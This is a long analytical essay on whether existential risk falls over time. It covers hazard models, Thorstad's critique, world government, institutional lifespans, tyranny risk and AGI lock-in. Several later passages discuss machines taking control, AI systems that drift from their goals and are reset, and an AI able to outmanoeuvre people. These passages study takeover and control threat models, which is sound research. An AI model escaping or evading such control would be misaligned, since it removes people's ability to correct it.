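The hazard falls in the simulation only because policy grows stricter forever. By year 400, around 2350, people consume about 2.5% of what their technology would allow, though that is still about 17 times as much as today. The dangerous technology still exists, so if enforcement lapses, the hazard returns to its unenforced level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not calculate the effect of a lapse, but it follows from their parameters.

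| Year of simulation | Hazard per year with policy | Hazard per year without policy | Chance of catastrophe in a one-year lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (today) | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.0011 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 0.0007 | 0.097 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.0004 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 500 | 0.0003 | 5.3 | 99.5% |

At a rate of 5.3 a year, a catastrophe would come after about ten weeks on average. A lapse in policy today would change nothing, because the planner isn't yet making any sacrifices, but a lapse in year 400 would carry an even chance of catastrophe. The better the policy has worked, and the longer technology has grown under it, the worse a complete failure becomes. Changing β would not help, because β affects the hazard only when people are making sacrifices.

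Real lapses would usually be milder than the one behind the 51% figure, a year in which everybody uses every dangerous technology and nobody spends anything on safety. People need time to build what the law used to forbid, and safety equipment keeps working for a while after inspections end. If weaker enforcement in year 400 let people consume twice their planned share, the hazard would quadruple to about 0.0018, and a year of this would add a little over 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

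Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that under a wide range of hazard functions, policy must keep getting stricter, with x falling towards zero, unless technology itself makes the world safer fast enough. At γ = 1.5, fast enough would mean that each doubling of technology cuts the hazard by roughly 30% without any change in policy. In another version of their model, people add independent safeguards, each of which cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The sacrifices then grow much more slowly and the hazard falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, but policy still has to tighten without end.

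### One planner and many governments

This is an argument for lasting policy, but not for a single global authority. The planner is used to find the best policy, and the model does not specify who carries it out. National regulators, treaties and industry standards could all reduce x. If a hundred governments together made the sacrifices the planner would choose, the hazard rate would follow the same curve as it does under the planner.

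Governments may not follow the planner's path, because the planner counts the whole value of survival, while a single government has reason to count only its own people's share. If governments gave survival a twentieth of its full weight, as a country with 5% of the world's population might, and the other parameters stayed the same, the hazard would keep rising until about year 210, peaking at around 1.6% a year, roughly nine times higher than on the planner's path. The hazard would still fall eventually, but the chance of long-run survival would drop from 65% to about 2 or 3%. Governments therefore need some way of acting on each other's behalf, which could be a world authority or a much looser arrangement.

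Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their results assume optimal policy. They note that Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal, even by the standards of governments that discount the future. If policy fails badly enough and for long enough, faster growth can raise the total risk instead of lowering it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a similar condition, that the risk eventually falls unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it.

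The effect of faster growth also depends on how policy fails. Governments that undervalue safety but respond to wealth become stricter as they get richer, so faster growth still brings the safer period forward. Growth does harm when safety measures advance independently of it and technology outpaces them, as in the earlier example where speeding up technology alone made catastrophe certain. AI may be closer to this second case if companies can train a new system in months while legislatures take years to write the rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument is no reason to oppose regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

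### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

The Kuznets curve is one of several explanations for the fall in risk that the time of perils hypothesis predicts. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges most of them. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why. Thorstad argues that the fall must also be steep and come soon if reducing existential risk now is to have the enormous value its advocates claim.

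Thorstad calls the economic argument one of the best available, but he had two main doubts about the version Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that version, consumption drives the risk and a separate safety sector lowers it. Thorstad objects that pessimists worry mostly about rogue AI and engineered germs, which come from advances in technology, not from consumption. He also doubts that enough resources will go to safety. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer to leave the cost to others, and politicians facing an election soon have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now.

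Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their current model is robust to his criticism. They have answered part of it, because the hazard now rises directly with technology if policy stays the same. But the new model assumes that β is larger than α, so at any fixed level of consumption, better technology makes people safer. That assumption fits a dangerous factory process, which does no harm if nobody uses it, better than it fits a recipe for a lethal virus or a copied AI model, which one person can misuse while everyone else forgoes the benefits. If knowledge itself is the danger, restraint by the majority may not lower the hazard much. They don't address his doubt about resources in the footnote, though they treat it as a limitation of their results.

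Even if the model is right, the published curve falls more slowly than the time of perils hypothesis requires. On that curve, the hazard takes nearly 700 years to fall to 1% a century, several times longer than the two centuries or so that would best support Thorstad's opponents. A higher β would shorten the dangerous period, but with 2% growth and γ at 1.5, the hazard can't fall faster than 1% a year in the long run.

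### Wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord adopts this idea and hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad finds the argument weak because neither writer explains why wisdom should increase sharply or how it would reduce the risk by a large factor. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments somewhat more patient, but voters are likely to reject a government far more patient than they are.

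The economic model is a partial answer, because its planner becomes more careful without becoming wiser. Greater patience would still have a large effect. At the simulation's values, doubling everyone's potential consumption eventually lowers the hazard by about 13%, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by about 43%.

Thorstad argues that uniting all countries could make existential risk at most twenty times more important to those in charge, because many countries already have at least 5% of the world's population. He considers this far less than pessimists need. But only China and India have that many people, and the United States has about 4%, so for most governments the increase would be larger. A twentyfold increase would still be substantial, since in the calculation above it is the difference between a 2 or 3% chance of survival and a 65% chance. It would not, however,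 make the hazard drop suddenly, and even a fully united planner has to wait centuries.

### Protective technology

Better technology can also lower the hazard directly. Vaccines protect against plagues, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory may make nuclear war less likely. This direct effect is the only cause of decline that could let an institution close, because the protection doesn't depend on continued restraint. If each doubling of technology halved the hazard by itself, 2% growth would reduce the hazard, now 0.1% a year, by about 2% annually. Even without any policy, the cumulative hazard would be 0.05 and the chance of survival 95%.

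Thorstad points out that protective technology can be dangerous too. More workers using existing tools could not stop a large asteroid, so full safety would require technology to deflect it. But anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord, who worries about existential risk more than most, thinks researching deflection would be a bad idea.

His example shows only that some protective work backfires. A vaccine is much harder to turn into a weapon than an asteroid deflector. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that choosing what to speed up may matter more than overall speed. They think that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer germs may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of science.

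### A limited stock of dangerous inventions

The risk from new inventions would also end if people ran out of dangerous things to invent. Thorstad doesn't discuss this possibility separately, but his general argument counts against it, since nothing in the record so far suggests that people are running out.

Even if the supply of new inventions ran out, the old ones would still exist. If twenty of them each left a hazard of 0.01% a year, as nuclear weapons left the danger of nuclear war, the combined hazard would be 0.2% a year, and the chance of survival would halve about every 350 years. Exhausting the urn would end the transition risk but not the state risk, so the office that examines new inventions could close, but the one that guards the old ones would still be needed.

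### Settling space

Some people also hope that humanity will spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the risk. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at one in ten thousand from all natural causes and one in six from causes of every kind. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to defeat a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth, and people who spread an engineered germ across the Earth could probably carry it to Mars.

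Ćirković replies that distance would protect people in other star systems. If nothing can travel faster than light, they might have years to prepare for a disaster that started elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this for the distant future but says that future is many millennia away.

Settling other planets can also add danger. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of producing a catastrophe that kills its own population. If catastrophes never spread, the chance of losing all five of five settled planets in the same century is one in 100,000. If one in ten spreads to every planet and kills everyone, the chance is about 5%. With ten planets it is nearly 10%, about the same as staying on Earth. Adding planets lowers the risk only if catastrophes spread rarely enough to make up for the extra places where they can start.

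### AI that enforces agreements

Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this aside in a footnote because it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large gap in his case, since AI is the most likely cause of a fall in risk as sudden as his opponents need. An AI could inspect laboratories and data centres around the clock, and copies could take over if it failed, so lapses in inspection might be much less likely than with human inspectors.

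The Kuznets curve does not show that growth would protect people if machines took control. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats the curve as a result about economies that humans still run, and separately considers a future in which people survive but gradually and permanently lose their power. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard falls because the planner puts a high value on people's lives. If machines made the decisions, greater wealth would make people safer only if the machines valued human survival too.

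An AI strong enough to hold great powers to an agreement would also be hard to correct if it had a fault. Suppose that switching it on carried a one-off 5% chance of catastrophe, and that it then cut the hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. The lower hazard would take 57 years to make up for the initial risk. After that, humanity would be more likely to have survived with the AI than without it, though it would still face a constant hazard of 0.01% a year.

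## How reliable a permanent institution would have to be

An authority that held the hazard at 0.01% a year for a thousand years would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving that period. With no authority and a hazard of 1% a year, the chance would be about one in 23,000. This comparison assumes that the authority never fails. Empires, treaties and governments do fail, so the calculation also has to include the institution's own hazard rate.

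### The case for a world system of governance

Jebari and Adler base their case for lasting safety on theories of international relations. They define a "world system of governance" as global political institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. This could be a world state with a monopoly on force, or a union of sovereign states so closely tied that war between them is practically impossible, as in the European Union. They take no position on which is more likely.

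They expect such a system to lower extinction risk mainly by making war between great powers less likely, since they think only great powers have enough nuclear weapons to cause a nuclear winter that could threaten the whole species. The system would also end the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous things carelessly. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. A global body could also penalise countries that leave others to cut emissions, and governments might trust one another enough to build an asteroid deflector that any of them could misuse. Some of the money now spent on armed forces, which was $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023, might go towards reducing other dangers.

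Thorstad objects that a world state would value human survival only about twenty times as much as the United States does. Jebari and Adler reply that even leaders who cared no more about extinction than today's do would take fewer risks if they had no rivals to compete with, so the main benefit of a world state does not depend on its leaders caring more.

The reply avoids Thorstad's limit, but ending rivalry removes only the part of the hazard that rivalry causes. Ending rivalry and failures to cooperate would cut the hazard more than twentyfold only if they caused more than 95% of it. A laboratory accident or a lone terrorist could still cause a catastrophe. Jebari and Adler accept that the risk might not fall to zero and that the size of the reduction is hard to predict.

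They also accept that a system likely to unravel after a few centuries might not be enough to support the time of perils hypothesis. Their reason for expecting it to last is that several theorists do:

- Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can enforce a right to this. Any other arrangement will eventually break down.
- Francis Fukuyama argues that liberal democracy satisfies human needs better than its competitors. Democracies seldom fight one another, so a world of democracies would have little reason to arm.
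- Daniel Deudney thinks that a system in which states control one another's weapons would be stable, at least while the Earth is the only geopolitical actor.

Each theorist gives a reason why one cause of collapse would be weak. None gives a failure rate, and a system that is safe from that cause can still collapse from another. Wendt's argument may also support a weaker conclusion than permanence. If the struggle for recognition keeps pushing the world towards a single state, it would do so again after a collapse, which is a reason to expect lapses to be short but not to expect that there would be none.

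Wendt guesses that a world state will arrive in about 200 years. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to both of those centuries, humanity would have a 69% chance of surviving until then. Jebari and Adler claim only that the centuries and perhaps millennia after the dangerous period are likely to be survivable, and do not claim to have shown that humanity will last a billion years.

### An institution that sometimes fails

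As an illustration, suppose that a permanent authority keeps the hazard at 0.01% a year while it works, and that the hazard returns to 1% a year when the authority fails. Suppose also that the authority lasts an average of 200 years and that replacing it takes an average of 20.

An average cycle lasts 220 years, so enforcement is missing about 9% of the time. The cumulative hazard over one cycle is

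200 × 0.0001 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22

If an authority cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.01% a year, but lapses for 20 years after every 200 years of work, the average hazard is 0.1% a year. The world is a hundred times safer while the authority works, but only ten times safer over the long run. Ten-elevenths of the remaining risk comes from the lapses. If the authority removed all risk while it worked, the average hazard would fall only to 0.09%. If people instead rebuilt it in ten years rather than twenty, the average would fall to 0.06%.

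At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%. This is slightly too low, because it counts all 20 years of an average lapse even when a catastrophe cuts the lapse short. The full calculation gives a long-run hazard of about 0.087%, a 42% chance of surviving the first thousand years, and an average survival time of about 1,160 years instead of 100. The simple average is close enough for most purposes.

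If nobody rebuilds the authority after it fails, humanity survives about 290 years on average. The authority adds roughly its own lifetime to the hundred years humanity could have expected without it, and humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1%.

Thorstad reaches a similar result in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same risk and the same value, so removing all risk for a few centuries adds only the value of those few centuries. He allows that people might found institutions that last that long. Cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would be worth more. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and a permanent cut to 2% raises that to 49.

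Thorstad calls such gains modest because he is testing the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. By most other standards, adding 4,500 years of civilisation would be a very large achievement for one institution. But those years depend on the reduction in risk lasting, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence".

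### What 90% survival over a thousand years would take

A 90% chance of surviving a thousand years allows a cumulative hazard of about 0.105. A residual hazard of 0.01% a year would use up almost all of that even if the authority never failed, so this calculation assumes that enforced years carry no risk. If the hazard during a lapse is 1% a year, lapses can total about ten and a half years over the millennium. The original authority would lapse for about 91 years.

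| Arrangement | Time without enforcement | Survival over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One institution that lasts 200 years, with 20 years to rebuild | 9.1% | 40% |
| One institution that lasts 1,900 years, with 20 years to rebuild | 1.0% | 90% |
| One institution that lasts 200 years, with 2 years to rebuild | 1.0% | 91% |
| Two independent institutions, each lasting 200 years with 20 years to rebuild | 0.8% | 92% |

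The table uses the simple average. On the full calculation, an institution would reach 90% if it lasted about 1,550 years, which is still nearly eight times the original lifespan.

Rebuilding in two years might be possible if most of the pieces survived the failure, such as trained inspectors, records of who owns what, and laws that national courts still applied. If the same event scattered the staff and destroyed the records, the successor would have to start almost from nothing. A quick rebuild also helps only if the hazard is slow to cause harm, and by Baruch's estimate even a two-year gap would give a rival time to build a bomb.

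The pair of institutions works because each is missing one-eleventh of the time, so both are missing at once only 1/11 × 1/11 of the time, or one year in 121 on average. A third institution would reduce that to one year in 1,331 and raise survival over the millennium to about 99%. Adding one looks like the easiest improvement, since no institution has to be more durable than before. The calculation assumes that each institution could control the danger alone. Two agencies that each inspected half the world's laboratories would not meet this condition, because if either failed, half the laboratories would go uninspected.

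### Failures that strike together

The two institutions would also have to fail for unrelated reasons. Both could fail because of a war between great powers, a worldwide depression, or a long quiet period that persuaded voters everywhere that the danger had been exaggerated.

Suppose that one in ten of each institution's failures comes from a shared cause, and that enforcement then takes 20 years to return. A joint collapse comes once every 2,000 years on average, which leaves the world without enforcement about 1% of the time. Separate failures that overlap bring the total to about 1.7%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years falls from 92% to about 85%. If half of the failures have a shared cause, it falls to about 61%. Adding more institutions of the same kind would not prevent joint collapses, so with one failure in ten shared, even a hundred institutions could not raise the chance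 of survival above about 91%.

Lapses may also be more dangerous than ordinary years without enforcement. An authority that collapses because the great powers have gone to war leaves the technology uncontrolled just when governments most want to use it. If the hazard in a lapse were 3% a year instead of 1%, the original institution would leave an average hazard of about 0.28% a year and a 6% chance of surviving the millennium. Late lapses could be worse still if technology keeps advancing, because policy then has to keep tightening indefinitely and each lapse removes controls on more technology than the last.

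Deudney offers an alternative to one central authority. As Jebari and Adler describe it, he wants states to take weapons out of readiness, separate their parts and slow down their use. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. States would still deter one another, but no single institution would hold all the weapons, so nobody could take over the world by seizing control of one institution.

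Whether divided control makes people safer depends on whether the danger comes from acting or from failing to act. The table shows how often a system of three independent authorities fails when each authority is unreliable one-eleventh of the time.

| Rule for making a decision | Danger comes from a reckless action | Danger comes from a failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.08% of the time | 25% of the time |
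| Any two must agree | 2.3% of the time | 2.3% of the time |
| Any one can act alone | 25% of the time | 0.08% of the time |

A rule of unanimity works very well for a nuclear arsenal, where the aim is to prevent a launch that should not happen. It would work badly against a secret laboratory or an illegal training run, because three authorities might not agree in time to stop it. Many of the dangers from AI look like the second kind, since a developer can proceed unless somebody intervenes. Deudney designed his controls for weapons that states already hold. They would fit AI best where it resembles an arsenal, such as a small number of very powerful systems whose owners need several keys to switch them on.

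### How long institutions have lasted

The 200 years in the model is roughly what the historical record suggests for empires. Samuel Arbesman, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), found that ancient empires lasted a little over two centuries on average and that their lifespans fitted a constant hazard, so an old empire was no more likely to fall in a given year than a young one. At that rate, about one empire in a hundred would last a thousand years.

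Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), studied hundreds of premodern states and found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. In the two-state model, the long-run share of time without enforcement depends only on the average lifespan and the average time to rebuild, so ageing would not change it if those averages stayed the same. But if institutions grow more fragile with age, a first century without failure would be weak evidence about the third, and the founders' great-grandchildren would have good reason to trust the authority just as it was becoming more likely to fail.

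Modern institutions have tended not to last as long as empires. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put the typical life of a national constitution at about 19 years. But countries usually replace a constitution that ends, often soon. An institution that lasted 19 years and took two years to replace would be missing 9.5% of the time, almost the same as one that lasted 200 years and took 20 to replace.

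International organisations are the closest match to a global authority over AI. According to Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020), more than a third of those founded since 1815 have ceased to exist. The true failure rate may be higher, because an organisation can keep its offices and budget long after it has stopped enforcing anything.

None of these samples contains a world authority, which could last longer or less long than the states in the record. Neighbours conquered many of those states, and a world authority would have no neighbours. But when a single country's constitution collapses, the rest of the world carries on and may help to restore order. If a global authority collapsed, nobody would be outside it to help. The record is therefore weak evidence about the exact lifespan, but it gives little support for assuming 1,900 years. Relying on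 shorter lapses and independent backups would require less that is unprecedented.

### Whether advanced AI could make institutions last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think technology could break with this record. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal, such as enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

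A constitution is a few thousand words that later judges have to interpret, and they can't ask its drafters about cases the drafters never imagined. An AI system could store a far more detailed version of the founders' intentions, and people could consult it about new cases. Comparing digital copies can also correct errors. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of recording something wrongly, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies this falls to about 0.001%. If the copies are in different parts of the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

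The institution must also keep acting on those intentions. Human officials grow old, change their minds and have ambitions of their own. An AI workforce need not age, but its makers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem. The systems would not have to be smarter than humans, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competitors.

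The systems might still drift from their goals as they learned about a changing world. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their answers. A very cautious institution could avoid confusing questions altogether by stopping research in philosophy, or even by halting technological progress.

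A dominant institution would then have to keep its dominance. Its loyal AI systems would far outnumber everybody else, so it could watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues think the only external threats that could end it are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or some upheaval in the physics of the universe.

They are most confident about storing information and holding off rivals, and less so about alignment and drift. They give at least a 20% chance that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, and are much more confident about millions of years on Earth. They are estimating what people could build if they tried, and say little about whether people would choose to. Their argument also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let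 it defend itself.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, makes a much more thorough case than earlier work. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays, and says that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of what was missing. But it replaces a failure rate taken from history with an engineering argument that nobody has tested, and several of its safeguards depend on the kind of independence discussed above. Finnveden and colleagues say that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger disturbances. Copies of one AI system also share whatever flaws its training left in its goals, so keeping many copies in different places protects well against earthquakes but may be no better than keeping one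 if the training went wrong.

They suggest that an institution need not be so stable from the start. Its founders could make it last a few decades, use that time to make it last a few centuries, and so on. Suppose that, in the two-state model, the chance of failure begins at 1 in 200 a year and halves every century. The expected number of lapses is 0.5 in the first century, 0.25 in the second, and one in total over all time. A 20-year lapse at 1% a year adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard, so if enforced years carry no risk, the long-run survival probability is 82%. It is zero if the failure rate stays fixed, however low, or if the improvements dwindle too fast.

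### The authority's own hazard

So far this section has considered only the risk that the authority sometimes stops working. Someone could also capture it and rule the world as a tyrant. If the chance of that is 0.1% each year, the chance over a thousand years is 63%, and over unlimited time capture is certain. Anyone who supports a permanent authority because small yearly risks add up must count this risk too, since it adds up in the same way.

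The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known estimate of the danger in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat", which he quotes on Econlib (2008). He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. As a constant hazard, that is about 0.005% a year, a twentieth of the figure above. But his estimate includes futures in which no world government forms. If a world government had a one in four chance of forming, and totalitarianism on that scale could arise only from one, his 5% would imply a 20% chance of lasting totalitarianism once a world government had formed.

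Caplan's reasoning starts from the problem of succession. New leaders may relax the system, as Khrushchev did after Stalin's death, so to last, a totalitarian state must choose true believers. But as long as freer countries exist, it must expose future leaders to the outside world or fall behind its rivals, and that contact weakens their faith. In an earlier post, Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. A world government would have no freer neighbours for its officials to envy. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the reason for creating one, and urges people who want countries to unite against such dangers to consider whether unification might be the greater threat.

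*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5%, because most forms of long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. This only partly answers Caplan, whose estimate was for a regime lasting a thousand years, not for ever. Stephen Clare later estimated for the same organisation, as David Althaus reports, that the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely is about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that such a regime will control a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future. Much of the gap between 5% and 1 in 30,000 may come from how long each estimate requires the regime to last.

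Clare also argues that most other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. That is much less reassuring if those countries have already handed their powers to one authority. 80,000 Hours accepts that greater global unity could lead to a stable totalitarian regime, but thinks some more cooperation is probably worth the risk because of the catastrophes it could prevent. It is unsure how to weigh the risk against the benefit.

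Whether that trade is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the original hazard. If an authority cuts the hazard from 1% a year to 0.1% but adds a 0.1% annual risk of tyranny, the total is 0.2%, and one disaster or the other occurs every 500 years on average instead of every 100. If the original hazard is only 0.1%, the same tenfold cut leaves 0.01%, and the risk of tyranny brings the total to 0.11%, slightly worse than having no authority. Estimates for nuclear war alone range from below 0.1% a year to above 1%.

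That comparison treats a tyranny as being as bad as extinction. Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. If people recover from it with that potential intact, he counts it as a dark age. The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer writes in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) that the argument from existential risk is hard for his side to answer, and that it supports a fairly intrusive state, though not concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues instead that giving a global government the powers Bostrom describes would probably raise existential risk overall.

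How long a tyranny would last therefore matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose again that someone captures the authority once in a thousand years on average. If each tyranny lasts 50 years, the world spends about 5% of its time under one. If each lasts a thousand years, the world spends half its time under one. If none ever ends, the world eventually lives under tyranny permanently.

Past experience supports the shorter figure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) points out that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, and that they tend to fall to internal resistance, war or the succession problem. A world authority would have no outsiders to fight. AI officials who never died could remove the succession problem, although this may matter less than Caplan supposes. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg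 in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. AI police and soldiers who never disobeyed would matter more, because they would deprive rebels of the insiders that coups often depend on. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad.

An AI system might make an authority more reliable than past institutions have been, but a system that could keep it faithful to its founders for 1,900 years could keep it faithful to a usurper for just as long. The designers would need a system that protects the authority from collapse without protecting anyone who takes it over.

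Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives part of an answer by considering a future in which the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it turns into a world government without anyone having founded one. If a private company ran the project, its chief executive might outwit the board and become a dictator. If several governments shared real control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

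Sharing control among several governments lowers the calculated risk of autocratic control. If autocrats capture a government once in a thousand years on average and hold it for 50 years each time, they would control a project run by that government alone about 5% of the time. If three such governments shared the project and any two could control it, autocrats would hold a majority about 0.7% of the time. The calculation again assumes that captures are independent, but authoritarian movements can spread across borders. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%.

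## What a temporary institution can achieve

The cumulative chance that someone captures an authority grows for as long as the authority exists, so it makes sense to close it once nobody needs it. But a temporary institution, which closes on a set date or when the world meets a stated condition, lowers the hazard only while it is open. If the cumulative hazard over all time is infinite, removing fifty years' worth leaves it infinite, so a temporary institution cannot by itself turn certain ruin into possible survival.

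A temporary institution can still raise the odds of reaching a safer period. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and an institution holds it at 0.1% for fifty years. The chance of surviving those years rises from 60.5% (0.99⁵⁰) to 95.1% (0.999⁵⁰), which is 1.57 times as high. The chance of reaching any later date rises by the same factor, because reaching it requires surviving the first fifty years. If people then cut the hazard by 5% a year, as described earlier, the long-run survival probability is 78% with the institution and 50% without it. If the hazard instead returns to 1% permanently, the long-run survival probability is zero with or without the institution.

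### What happens after it closes

Suppose the danger would have ended by itself in year 40, for instance because a defence became cheap enough for everyone. The institution raises the chance of surviving until then from 67% to 96%. Its last ten years are unnecessary, but its founders could not have known that when they chose the closing date. Closing in year 30 would have lowered the chance by eight percentage points, to 88%. Staying open ten years too long prolongs whatever people lose by living under the restrictions and leaves more time in which someone might capture the institution.

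If the danger instead returns undiminished in year 50, the institution has only postponed catastrophe. Fifty years at 0.1% carry about as much total risk as five years at 1%, so the delay is about 45 years, which most people would still welcome. The chance of catastrophe passes one half in year 114 instead of year 69, and the average wait is 144 years instead of 100. Over a thousand years the institution makes little difference, raising the chance of survival from about one in 23,000 to about one in 15,000.

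The result is worse if governments and companies spend the fifty years preparing for the day the controls end. If their rush afterward raised the hazard to 2% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 96 years, slightly shorter than if the institution had never existed.

The danger may also lie in a single step that somebody will take sooner or later, such as switching on the first AI system able to outmanoeuvre people. If that step carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a fifty-year ban leaves the chance at 10% unless people use the time to make the step safer. If research cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year, it falls to 6% after ten years and to about 2% after 32.

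Waiting can also add risk. A successful step might end other dangers, for example if advanced AI made nuclear war much less likely, and each year of delay would then prolong them. If those dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 32 years, which raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to 95%. A delay of a century brings it back to about 90%, because by then the step is almost safe but people have run a risk of nearly 10% from everything else. If the other dangers pose a risk of 1% a year, even one year's delay lowers the overall chance of survival. If the step would not reduce the other dangers, people face them whether they wait or not, so delay adds no risk.

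### Waiting for an uncertain solution

Nobody knows when a safer period will arrive. Suppose each year has a 2% chance of bringing a solution that permanently ends the danger. The average wait is then 50 years, and the chance that no solution has arrived after t years is about e^(−t/50), which is 37% after 50 years, 14% after 100 and 5% after 150.

Without an institution, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and the solution has a 2% chance of arriving. Years in which neither happens don't affect which comes first, so the solution comes first with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. An institution that holds the hazard at 0.1% until the solution arrives raises this to 2/(2 + 0.1), or 95%. An institution that closes on a fixed date gives a probability between these two.

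| When the institution closes | Chance that there is still no solution | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | | 67% |
| After 20 years | 67% | 76% |
| After 50 years | 37% | 85% |
| After 150 years | 5% | 94% |
| When there is a solution | 0 | 95% |

When the average wait is fifty years, closing after fifty years withdraws the protection too early in more than a third of cases. Extending the deadline doesn't bring the end any nearer, because after fifty years of failure the average remaining wait is still fifty years.

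A temporary institution does better here if it closes when a condition is met, provided that somebody can tell when that has happened. Officials will close it too early if they mistake a partial solution for a full one, and those whose jobs depend on the danger have a reason never to declare it solved.

There may also be no solution. If the chance of that is one in five at the start, it rises to 40% after 50 years without a solution and 83% after 150 years. By then, an institution that closes only on success is effectively permanent. Even while it operates, a risk of 0.1% a year eventually leads to ruin.

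If there is a solution, though, the institution can have a much shorter average life than the 1,900 years calculated earlier for a permanent one. Suppose it lasts 200 years on average and nobody ever rebuilds it. Each year brings a 2% chance of a solution, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of collapse, after which the chance of survival falls back to 67%, its level without an institution. The long-run survival probability is then (2 + 0.5 × 0.67)/2.6, or 90%. Even an institution with the 19-year life of a typical national constitution would raise the survival probability from 67% to 75%.

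The danger of capture shrinks in the same way. If the risk of capture is 0.1% a year, an authority that closes as soon as there is a solution has a little under a 5% chance of being captured.

Many treaties set a date by which members must decide the treaty's future. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The default matters a good deal. Suppose an institution closes unless its members vote to renew it, and they wrongly fail to do so one time in ten. Long-run survival is about 90% if they vote every 25 years, but about 77% if they vote every three years, because they have many more chances to make the mistake. Frequent reviews are much safer if the institution continues unless its members agree to end it.

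### How long current proposals would last

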